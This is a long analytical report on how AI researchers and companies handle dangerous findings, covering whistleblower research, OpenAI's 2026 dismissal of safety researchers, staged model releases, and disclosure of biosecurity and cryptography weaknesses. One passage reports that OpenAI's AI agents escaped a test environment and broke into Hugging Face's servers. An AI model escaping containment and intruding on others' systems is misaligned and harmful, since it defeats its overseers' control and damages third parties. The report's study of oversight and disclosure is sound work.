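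An AI researcher also has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator. The FAA's promise does not bind airlines, which usually don't learn who filed a report. NASA has run a similar system for railway workers, in which each participating railroad signs an agreement with the federal rail regulator and gives up its right to discipline staff for most of the mistakes they report. This is closer to what an AI researcher would need, but it protects workers only if their railroad agrees to take part.

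### Whistleblowers who spoke anyway

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers with far more to lose than a pilot with a ten-day deadline. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent about two hours on each case, going through interviews, news reports and academic sources, and recorded what had encouraged or discouraged the whistleblower.

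| What might have discouraged them | It did | It did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Worry about harming the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Beri and Baker give wide ranges because many cases were unclear. Between 43% and 83% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, and between 40% and 83% doubted that anyone would act. The higher figures include all the unclear cases. Where the evidence was clear, the two worries were about equally common (13 of 18 cases and 12 of 17). A channel that protected people perfectly but never acted on what they said would therefore solve only part of the problem.

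The whistleblowers' fear of retaliation was reasonable. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered it, and between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs. Half had first raised the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Many may have lost faith in internal reporting. However, the list includes only famous whistleblowers, so it would leave out cases that a manager quietly fixed.

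The same bias affects the study's most surprising finding, that only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker point out that a whistleblower who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous, and they suspect that stress also kept some people from thinking clearly about how to protect themselves. The sample is also so small that, even if it were representative, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The finding therefore doesn't show that researchers are indifferent to anonymity.

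All 30 people eventually spoke up, so the study provides little evidence about people who stayed silent out of fear. Suppose 100 employees notice something wrong and 80 of them fear retaliation. If one in ten of the fearful and half of the others speak up, there will be eight fearful whistleblowers and ten unafraid ones. A study of those 18 people would find that 44% had been afraid, compared with 80% of all 100 employees. Beri and Baker tried to make up for this by collecting information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too patchy to publish.

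One proposal is for a government office for AI whistleblowers to include an advice service for people who aren't sure they have reasonable cause to report anything. That would be close to a consultation channel, but the office would exist to investigate companies, so a researcher might distrust it much as pilots distrusted the FAA in 1975.

### What insiders at AI companies have said

There is less evidence from inside AI companies. Karl Koch of AIWI has heard from insiders who find it hard to judge risks, but his sample is small and probably leans towards the distrustful. An engineer whose manager ignored a worry has more reason to talk to a whistleblowing organisation than one whose manager gave a good answer. AIWI's conversations can show what puts some people off, but not how common those feelings are.

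Many AI employees have been willing to disagree with their industry as part of a group. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Being the only person to ask about a particular result is much riskier, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni had just lost their own jobs at OpenAI when they wrote their letter.

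### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed both men and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

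OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," and that its work requires a high degree of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations, but the company did not describe them.

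The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak wrote that the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its rules as the work went on, and that he made every effort to follow them.

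Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor the models. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, also said he had removed sensitive material from the document that the company called a leak.

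Wang, whose case did not involve outsiders, says OpenAI fired her for reading an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. By her account, she later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also deny leaking information to the news site The Information, which published an article in September about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest model. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

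It is still unclear which rules OpenAI thinks the three former employees broke. The company told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This leaves open whether the work with METR was part of the reason they lost their jobs. METR declined to comment. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and the three may leave out details that hurt their case. Without the evidence, an outsider can't tell whether they broke clear rules or followed ordinary practice that the company later decided to punish.

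Colleagues deciding whether to talk to an outside expert have the same problem. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and ask OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Nobody seems to have published a survey of the remaining staff, so the main evidence of a chilling effect comes from the people who were fired. Some employees probably did become more careful, because even a modest chance that the researchers' account is true makes calling an outsider look dangerous.

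Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements allow METR to examine OpenAI's systems, but engineers with a private worry still need to know whether they may talk to METR about it.

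### Lawyers and ombudspersons

Some large organisations employ an ombudsperson, whom staff can consult off the record about a problem at work. Ombudspersons work outside the normal management structure and don't take sides. They can explain the employee's options, and telling them about a problem does not normally count as reporting it to the organisation. Their role is close to that of a consultation channel, and an ombudsperson inside an AI company could perhaps hear details that the employee isn't allowed to share with outsiders.

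Ombudspersons cannot guarantee confidentiality. Professional standards let them break it if they see an imminent risk of serious harm, which may be exactly what a researcher with a dangerous result is worried about. Courts may also demand their records. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a former employee of an aircraft maker sued over the loss of his job and wanted documents from the company's ombudsman. The company argued that staff would stop confiding in the office if courts could see what they had said. The federal appeals court was not convinced and refused to recognise a special privilege for ombudsmen.

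Legal privilege gives a conversation with one's own lawyer much stronger protection. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers could submit anonymous tips through a lawyer, who would know the client's identity and could pass on questions from the authorities.

That privilege is harder to extend to a scientist. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an appeals court decided that privilege could cover an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, but not if the client wanted the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. By the same reasoning, privilege might not protect an engineer who hires a lawyer mainly to get a biologist's opinion of an experiment. AIWI's plan to introduce its experts to a client's lawyers therefore looks safest when the client has a real legal question, such as whether the law protects a report to the government.

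### When one kind of protection weakens another

People can have good reason to trust a channel that is independent or anonymous, or that has legal privilege, expert staff, prompt replies or a long record of keeping secrets. No channel is likely to offer all of these in full, because some of them conflict.

Independent advisers can lack technical expertise. NASA can hire retired pilots, whose experience stays useful for years. AI methods change much faster, so the people best able to judge a new training method probably work for the companies competing to find one. Former employees may still own shares in their old company or be bound by its confidentiality agreements. An adviser who is independent of the employer may also be unable to protect the person who asks. If Korbak's account is right, METR's independence made its report on the Hugging Face attack more believable but did not save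 his job.

Independence from the regulator matters too, but NASA did not have to be independent of the whole government, and the FAA even funded its reporting program. Pilots mainly needed their reports to be read by someone who had no power to punish them and no use for their names. An AI researcher might also need assurance that the finding won't reach government agencies that could want it for themselves, as intelligence agencies have wanted software flaws.

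Anonymity makes it harder to give good advice. An expert who reads that "a training change made a model much better at planning" will want to know how large the model was, what the change was and how the team measured the result. The answers may identify the person who asked. Suppose 1,000 people could have sent the question, and each detail is true of one in five of them. If the details are unrelated, three of them leave eight possible senders:

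1,000 ÷ 5³ = 8

A fourth detail leaves only one or two people who could have asked the question. An employer who saw it could probably work out who asked from who had been in which meetings.

NASA knows the reporter's name for a short time, so its analysts can call for missing facts before they send back the strip with the name on it. But the pilot has to trust them during those days, and the analysts can't call again once the name is gone. Third Opinion never learns the name, so if a frightened or busy user stops logging in, the advice has to rely on what the first message included. An AI researcher may need several rounds of questions over a few weeks, so a trusted intermediary who knows the name and keeps it from the experts would probably work better than complete anonymity. However, that intermediary would be a single person whom a court or a hacker could target.

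Legal privilege has a similar drawback. It lets a researcher speak more freely, but only if a lawyer takes part, and the adviser may have to limit the discussion to what the lawyer needs to know.

Replying to each enquiry takes staff time. The whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. Critics cited by Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 employees sort these tips, or two or three tips per employee every working day. That might be enough time to pick out the promising tips, but not to explain to each sender why a fear is or isn't justified. A consultation channel would have to do that for everyone, including the many whose results turn out to be harmless. It could manage this if it received far fewer enquiries, but it might then struggle to hide any one researcher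 among the others.

A record of kept secrets takes a long time to build and is easy to misread early on. Suppose a new channel leaks one consultation in 50, which most researchers would find unacceptable. After 30 consultations it would still have a better than even chance of a spotless record:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

After 300 consultations, the chance would be about 0.2%. NASA collects that many reports in less than a day, but an adviser for AI researchers might need years. Some leaks would also go unnoticed, especially if a rival used an idea without saying where it came from.

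NASA shows pilots what becomes of their reports by publishing them without names and sending out a newsletter about the lessons. Reading about another crew's altitude mistake does no harm. But if a confidential adviser to AI researchers published the most impressive cases, that would risk spreading the dangerous ideas people had brought in confidence. If the adviser published nothing, researchers would have to trust the adviser's discretion and competence without evidence.

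## What happened when AI developers took dangerous findings to outsiders?

No confidential adviser to AI developers has published its case histories, but several companies have explained how they handled their own alarming findings. The earliest well-known example involved little private advice.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It wrote unusually convincing text for its time, and the company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but held back the full one. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

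During those nine months OpenAI shared the larger versions with researchers at four institutions, who studied how people might misuse them and whether software could recognise their output. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave those researchers time to work, but it did not keep the technology scarce for long, because two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model in August.

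Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried to copy it too. In June he announced that he would publish the result, and OpenAI staff and other researchers then contacted him. He decided not to publish, mainly to support a habit of caution that might matter more for later models. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. Leahy is one of the few individual AI developers known to have taken advice before a release, and he got it only because he had announced his plan online.

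### Microsoft and the DNA suppliers

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a bioengineer at the company, shared their findings with the affected firms before making them public. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to compare each order with genes known to be dangerous. In October 2023, Horvitz and Wittmann began testing whether AI design tools could alter a harmful protein enough for its gene to pass this check. They worked only on computers, using more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern, and never made any of the proteins.

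Four screening programs gave very different results, and the weakest reportedly missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned versions. Microsoft then followed a practice from software security and confidentially reported the problem to US officials, biosecurity organisations, DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software. The makers of most of the programs updated them. After the updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the original protein.

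About 3% of those versions could still get through, and nobody knows how many would be harmful. The updates also do nothing about suppliers that don't screen orders. But the people who received the warning could act on it, and most did before the public heard about the problem.

Wittmann and colleagues posted a first account in December 2024, about 14 months after the work began, and *Science* published the finished paper in October 2025. The team left out the most sensitive data and code and gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva. Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS, which checks who they are and what they plan to do with it. IBBIS sets stricter conditions for more dangerous material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep this going. For this one paper, at least, the arrangement is close to the secure system that the US biosecurity board found missing during the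 bird flu dispute.

Horvitz had advantages that most researchers lack. He could speak for Microsoft and had advised the US president on science, so officials and suppliers had good reason to take his call. Sean Ekins's company, which had a similar result two years earlier, met its security experts through a conference invitation.

### HAWK: a warning to the designers

Anthropic's first major cryptographic finding concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check who sent a message, and HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most schemes now in use. HAWK had reached the third round of a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards for cryptography. Experts had reviewed it for two years.

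Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing costs. The attack cut the effective length of HAWK's keys in half. For the smallest version, the cost of recovering a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times less work

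The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also asked academics to check its findings and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July, four to eight weeks after telling the designers, it published the full attack, including demonstration code, and posted it to NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the industry site PostQuantum.com.

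Nobody was using HAWK yet, so a leak in June would have done little damage. Keeping the finding private for weeks mainly gave the designers a chance to check it for mistakes before the announcement. The check was worth doing because the researcher who had supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

Checking the second finding that Anthropic published that day took far longer. The model had improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Unlike the HAWK attack, it was much too slow to test by running it. A developer with a result like this may have to show it to an outside expert just to learn whether there is anything to worry about.

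Anthropic ended its July report by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences. It thought academia, government and industry would all have to help answer the question. By then the US government and the leading AI companies may already have been discussing a harder case.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so programmers cannot fix them by correcting a few lines of code, as PHP's developers could, and users have to switch to different algorithms.

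The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and it isn't clear whether both companies found the same weaknesses. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports for the news site Axios that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began talking privately in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

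If the conversations began in the summer, the secret lasted between two and six months. Anthropic was also sharing its HAWK results with the government around then, so the earliest talks may have been about milder findings.

More people learned of the findings before the public heard anything. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The internet security company Cloudflare was also briefed, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he could not yet give all the details.

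The public warning came on 2 December, when the NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Post-quantum cryptography is a family of newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the versions that NIST has adopted. The NSA, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the White House's cyber office added that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the advice that day.

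The government could tell people to switch algorithms without revealing the weakness because the replacement already existed. PHP's security team had to show its flaw to nearly 100 companies so they could prepare patches and defences. An administrator can install a post-quantum algorithm without knowing why the old one is weaker than everyone thought, so a much smaller group could keep this secret.

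But replacing the old algorithms will take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones earlier. Google's target is 2029, and the US government's own deadline is 2030. When the public learned of the weaknesses, most affected systems still had them.

### What people made of the warning

The NSA's warning left much unexplained. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The research suggested a theoretical attack that a quantum computer might one day use, and Anthropic said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Otto connected the warning to this research.

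A reader could easily have concluded that the replacements were the problem and put off installing them, when the NSA wanted them installed without delay. The Financial Times reported on 3 December that unpublished discoveries had prompted the warning. The companies confirmed this two days later and said the lattice papers were unrelated.

Experts meanwhile tried to deduce the answer from the official advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected some of their reactions. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the problem was in the common 256-bit form of elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps to secure a large share of internet connections. He thought an older method, RSA, might still serve for a while. Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using either method was affected. Any administrator who could not install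 the new algorithms for another year therefore had conflicting advice about whether to rely on RSA until then.

Ollie Whitehouse, Chief Technical Officer of Britain's cyber security centre, did at least confirm that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. But the price of Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement.

Secrecy about the algorithms probably made the confusion worse, but it may have been the right choice. Naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look, which Nick Bostrom called an attention hazard. But if Valsorda read the official advice correctly, it had already revealed part of the answer. An expert attacker could follow Valsorda's reasoning, which an ordinary administrator might never hear about.

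### Did the NSA ask companies to stop?

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

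Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused this work. Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also heard that the government had asked for a pause, but did not know whether every company had agreed.

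In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they did not mention a pause.

The NSA responded to the reports on 8 December, saying in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the companies as a defence against foreign intelligence services targeting the companies' models, research and staff.

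That is a broad denial, and it could be true even if the agency had asked three companies to stop one kind of research, because officials might believe that a short pause to improve security would let the companies work faster afterwards. The New York Times, Reuters and Axios all relied on unnamed sources, possibly some of the same ones. But their accounts agree on the main point and the NSA did not specifically contradict it, so the agency probably did make some request of this kind.

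The agency may want more than a pause. According to Geo News, it has sent the companies proposals that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what customers can do with commercial models, and give the NSA the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements, who would enforce them, or how many companies they would cover.

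In the early 1980s, cryptographers agreed to a review process that let authors publish even if the NSA objected. Nobody has said whether an AI company could publish despite objections under the new proposals. A clearance requirement could also cut researchers off from their own work. One of Reuters's sources said the government might classify what some foreign cryptographers had written, leaving them unable to read it.

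### An adviser that can also delay a product

VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them down. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them or explain exactly what happened. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but mostly approves of it, and calls the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

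No other source here confirms this. If the NSA only tests models for companies that ask, it is offering them a valuable service. VandeHei thinks it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and respond to a sudden crisis in encryption. But if the agency can also delay a release, a company that reports an alarming ability may give it a reason to do so. Pilots distrusted the FAA for much the same reason, and an AI company has at least as much to lose from a delayed product.

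A company might still report everything, out of duty or because it expects the NSA to find out anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have come forward voluntarily in this case. Their example would be more reassuring if we knew what happened to the companies whose models the government rejected, and whether they had volunteered the information that counted against them.

The NSA also has a long-standing conflict of interest. The proposed first look would let it learn of each new weakness before the people who rely on the affected algorithm, and it once kept a Windows flaw secret for years so that it could use it. It seems to have acted faster this time. VandeHei writes that it issued the public warning sooner than even the companies had anticipated, then followed it with specific guidance that all three welcomed. But American secrets depend on the same algorithms, so the agency had a strong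 reason of its own to get them replaced. It might act differently if a weakness were found mainly in foreign systems.

### Should the research have slowed down?

The best-known case against a slowdown is Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of weaknesses in systems that people use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she objects to slowing discovery. People trust an algorithm because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a handful of companies.

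Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as *Fortune* disclosed above her article, but her argument does not depend on her commercial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement. Their decision to keep the findings secret fits her advice reasonably well, but the pause that both companies reportedly accepted does not.

In a podcast interview quoted by Geo News, Sam Altman said officials were right to decide who sees what and when, calling encryption an unusual case because so much is at stake for the state. VandeHei mentions another reason for a pause. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break codes, and a pause would leave fewer discoveries to steal. If the companies' security is as weak as some officials fear, each new attack they develop could help an adversary, however carefully they restrict access to it.

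Secrecy also protects messages that people have already sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Moving to a new algorithm doesn't protect a message that someone intercepted last year, which stays private only while the attacker has no way to decrypt it.

Any of this is useful only while the secret lasts. The formula for independent discoveries of software flaws gives a rough idea of how long that might be, if other groups make the same discovery once a year on average:

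| How long the secret must last | What will have happened by then | Chance that nobody else has found it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Anthropic and OpenAI will have replaced their own algorithms, or nearly | 61% |
| 3 years | The US government's 2030 deadline will have arrived | 5% |

One discovery a year is only a guess. If discoveries came five years apart on average, the chance of the secret lasting three years would be 55%. But five years looks optimistic, because two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, even if these were not the same ones. Secrecy can probably protect those who move early. It is much less likely to last until everyone has moved, and people who put off the work because they heard there was no immediate threat would be in the most danger.

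Foreign researchers also need not join a pause. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A source quoted by Geo News said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The pause might still be worthwhile if the companies used those months to make their research much harder to steal, but they have said little about this beyond mentioning tighter security around their most capable models.

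Pausing the research and keeping its results secret are separate decisions, and the evidence seems stronger for secrecy than for a pause. Defenders need to know how bad the weaknesses are and whether the replacements have similar ones, and they will learn this more slowly if the companies with the strongest models stop researching them.

### When only a few people know

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) worries about who is left to explain the danger to everyone else. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published one statement late on 3 December. It named no algorithms and gave no technical details, and NIST did not link to it from its home page. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Academic cryptographers mostly kept quiet. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy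 and would lose access to more information if they spoke out.

This makes it hard for anyone to challenge the official account. The government and the companies say there is no immediate threat, and Britain's cyber security centre agrees, but its knowledge came from the NSA. An independent cryptographer who saw the evidence might conclude that the danger is greater, or that the companies are exaggerating what their models can do, but apparently couldn't say so, which leaves everyone else guessing.

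Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can give confidential advice. Suppose a university researcher finds one of the same weaknesses in January 2027 and wonders whether to publish. The best-qualified experts would already know about it but could not discuss it. If one of them urged the researcher to wait, or refused to talk about the subject at all, the researcher might conclude that the result was correct and important. The researcher could go to the NSA, but might then be unable to ask anyone else.

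Telling more people would increase the risk of a leak, as the PHP repair showed. Including a few cryptographers with no ties to the companies or the intelligence agencies would probably be worth that risk, especially if they could publish their own judgement of how serious the problem was without giving technical details. Somebody may already have arranged this privately, but there is no public account of it.

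### What about the researchers themselves?

Leahy is the only person in these cases known to have weighed the decision as an individual. In the other cases, companies consulted outsiders, and they did so in quite different ways.

| Finding | Who heard before the public | How long it stayed private | What had changed by the time of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Few outsiders, since most of the study came later | OpenAI announced the danger at once but kept the full model for nine months | Other people had copied the model |
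| DNA screening | DNA suppliers, software makers, biosecurity bodies and US officials | About 14 months | Most of the tested programs had updates |
| HAWK | Its designers, academics, the US government and industry partners | Four to eight weeks after the designers heard | Nothing yet, but the designers withdrew it the next day |
| Weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 | The US government, then British officials and at least one other company | Apparently two to six months | The replacement existed, but most systems had not adopted it |

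As a company, Anthropic could send its own unpublished attack to HAWK's designers without breaching a confidentiality agreement, and could negotiate with the NSA through lawyers and executives. If one of its researchers had described the same attack to an outside friend, they might have lost their job and would have had much less influence over what the government did next.

The public accounts contain almost nothing about how these decisions began. Somebody at Anthropic or OpenAI must have been the first to suspect, from a model's output, that it had found a real weakness in the codes that protect the internet. The companies haven't said whether that person told a manager within the hour or spent weeks doubting the mathematics. They also haven't said whether the person wanted an outside opinion before the government heard about it, or thought the company should have told the government sooner.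 They have withheld the timeline, which makes it harder to find out.

According to Geo News, two anonymous sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers have complained about the pause. We therefore cannot tell from the joint statement whether the companies' own researchers agreed with their employers' and the government's decision, or had any say in it.

The cases available to study are also a biased sample. Microsoft and Anthropic wrote about findings that they had handled fairly well and that made their research look impressive. A company that buried an alarming result would have no reason to publish an account of it, and neither would a researcher who mentioned a worry to a manager and heard nothing more.

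## How could a channel for AI capability findings work?

A researcher whose manager never answers needs somewhere else to take the question. Biosafety committees, secret reviewers and software coordinators each offer part of a solution, but they all depend on conditions that a capability finding may not meet. The finding may have no fix, be very valuable to a competitor, and be simple enough to reveal in one sentence, and another laboratory may discover it within months.

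### What carries over from the older models

Biologists can lock a dangerous virus in a freezer or destroy it, and recreating it takes a laboratory and rare skills. A training method, however, stays in the heads of the people who found it, and a rival who hears about it can start using it the same day if they have enough computing power. Computing power is probably the nearest thing AI has to a laboratory, but a method that makes training cheaper lowers that barrier too.

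During an embargo, people may be able to protect whatever a training method threatens, as the DNA suppliers did after Microsoft's private warning, even though nobody can patch the method itself. An adviser who tells a researcher to wait should therefore be able to say who will use the time and for what.

A method's commercial value rules out many potential advisers because they work for competitors, but it also gives the employer its own reason to keep the method secret. In a large company, the more likely danger may be that colleagues start using the method immediately, which a rule about publication wouldn't prevent.

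| Property of the finding | Safeguard that it weakens | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| It has no fix | An embargo that gives a vendor time to write a patch | A short pause, if somebody can strengthen defences in the meantime |
| It is worth a fortune to a competitor | Review by independent experts | Advisers with no stake in a rival, whom the employer has accepted in advance |
| It fits in one sentence | Publishing the result without the details | Asking about the effect before describing the method |
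| Others will soon rediscover it | Long secrecy and slow committees | Answers within days, and a date when the secrecy ends |

Few findings have all four properties. A weak cipher may already have a replacement, and a skill that appears only in an enormous model can't spread by word of mouth. An adviser has to find out which properties apply before recommending anything.

### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

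The most detailed plan for handling such findings, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, dates from June 2024 and borrows from software security. Its designers, who interviewed 66 experts, defined dual-use capabilities as those that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack, or let a model escape human control.

Under the plan, the finder could be the developer, an outside evaluator such as METR, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder would send evidence to a coordinator, preferably a new office in the US government. A finder from outside the developer would also tell the developer. Congress would require the leading developers to report, and others could report voluntarily.

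The coordinator then triages the report, checking what sort of danger it describes and how urgent it is, taking into account the possible harm to the public and how easily someone could exploit the capability. The designers wanted a shared scale, modelled on one that software security staff use to decide whether to track a flaw, attend to it or act at once. Without a shared scale, they noted, one official might call ten expected deaths "high" while another might reserve the word for a thousand.

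The coordinator would then pass the report to an agency that Congress or the president has assigned to that danger. The health department would lead on biological weapons, for example, and the cyber-defence agency CISA on cyberattacks. Each lead agency would run a working group of officials, companies and outside specialists to check the finding and organise a response. The coordinator would handle any danger that no agency clearly covers, such as a model that can copy itself and operate on its own. The most severe cases would go to the president and the National Security Council.

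In the designers' example, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the result while the company tightens its security, and they then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in American infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

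This works in the example because adversaries can't get the company's model before the repairs are finished. The designers acknowledge that defenders need adversaries either to be unaware of the skill or to be unable to get a model that has it. A training method that can be described in one sentence could quickly undermine both conditions.

The plan would also have companies leave a model's architecture, data and training techniques out of their reports, because these are trade secrets that spies might steal from the coordinator. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) instead propose letting government officials see training techniques, while giving rival developers and independent experts only information about risks and safeguards. They concede that information about training can overlap with information about risks, and a training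 method that is itself dangerous belongs in both categories. Under either plan, an independent expert would need a special arrangement to see it.

The coordinator would have 15 staff to sort reports and send them on. Its budget would be about $8 million a year for between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. Having one obvious place to report would help a finder who wasn't sure whom to tell, but the plan doesn't provide an expert to help that person think before the government has the report. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some companies from testing rigorously. Confidential advice beforehand might reduce that problem, if asking a question did not set off a deadline for reporting.

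### What exists now

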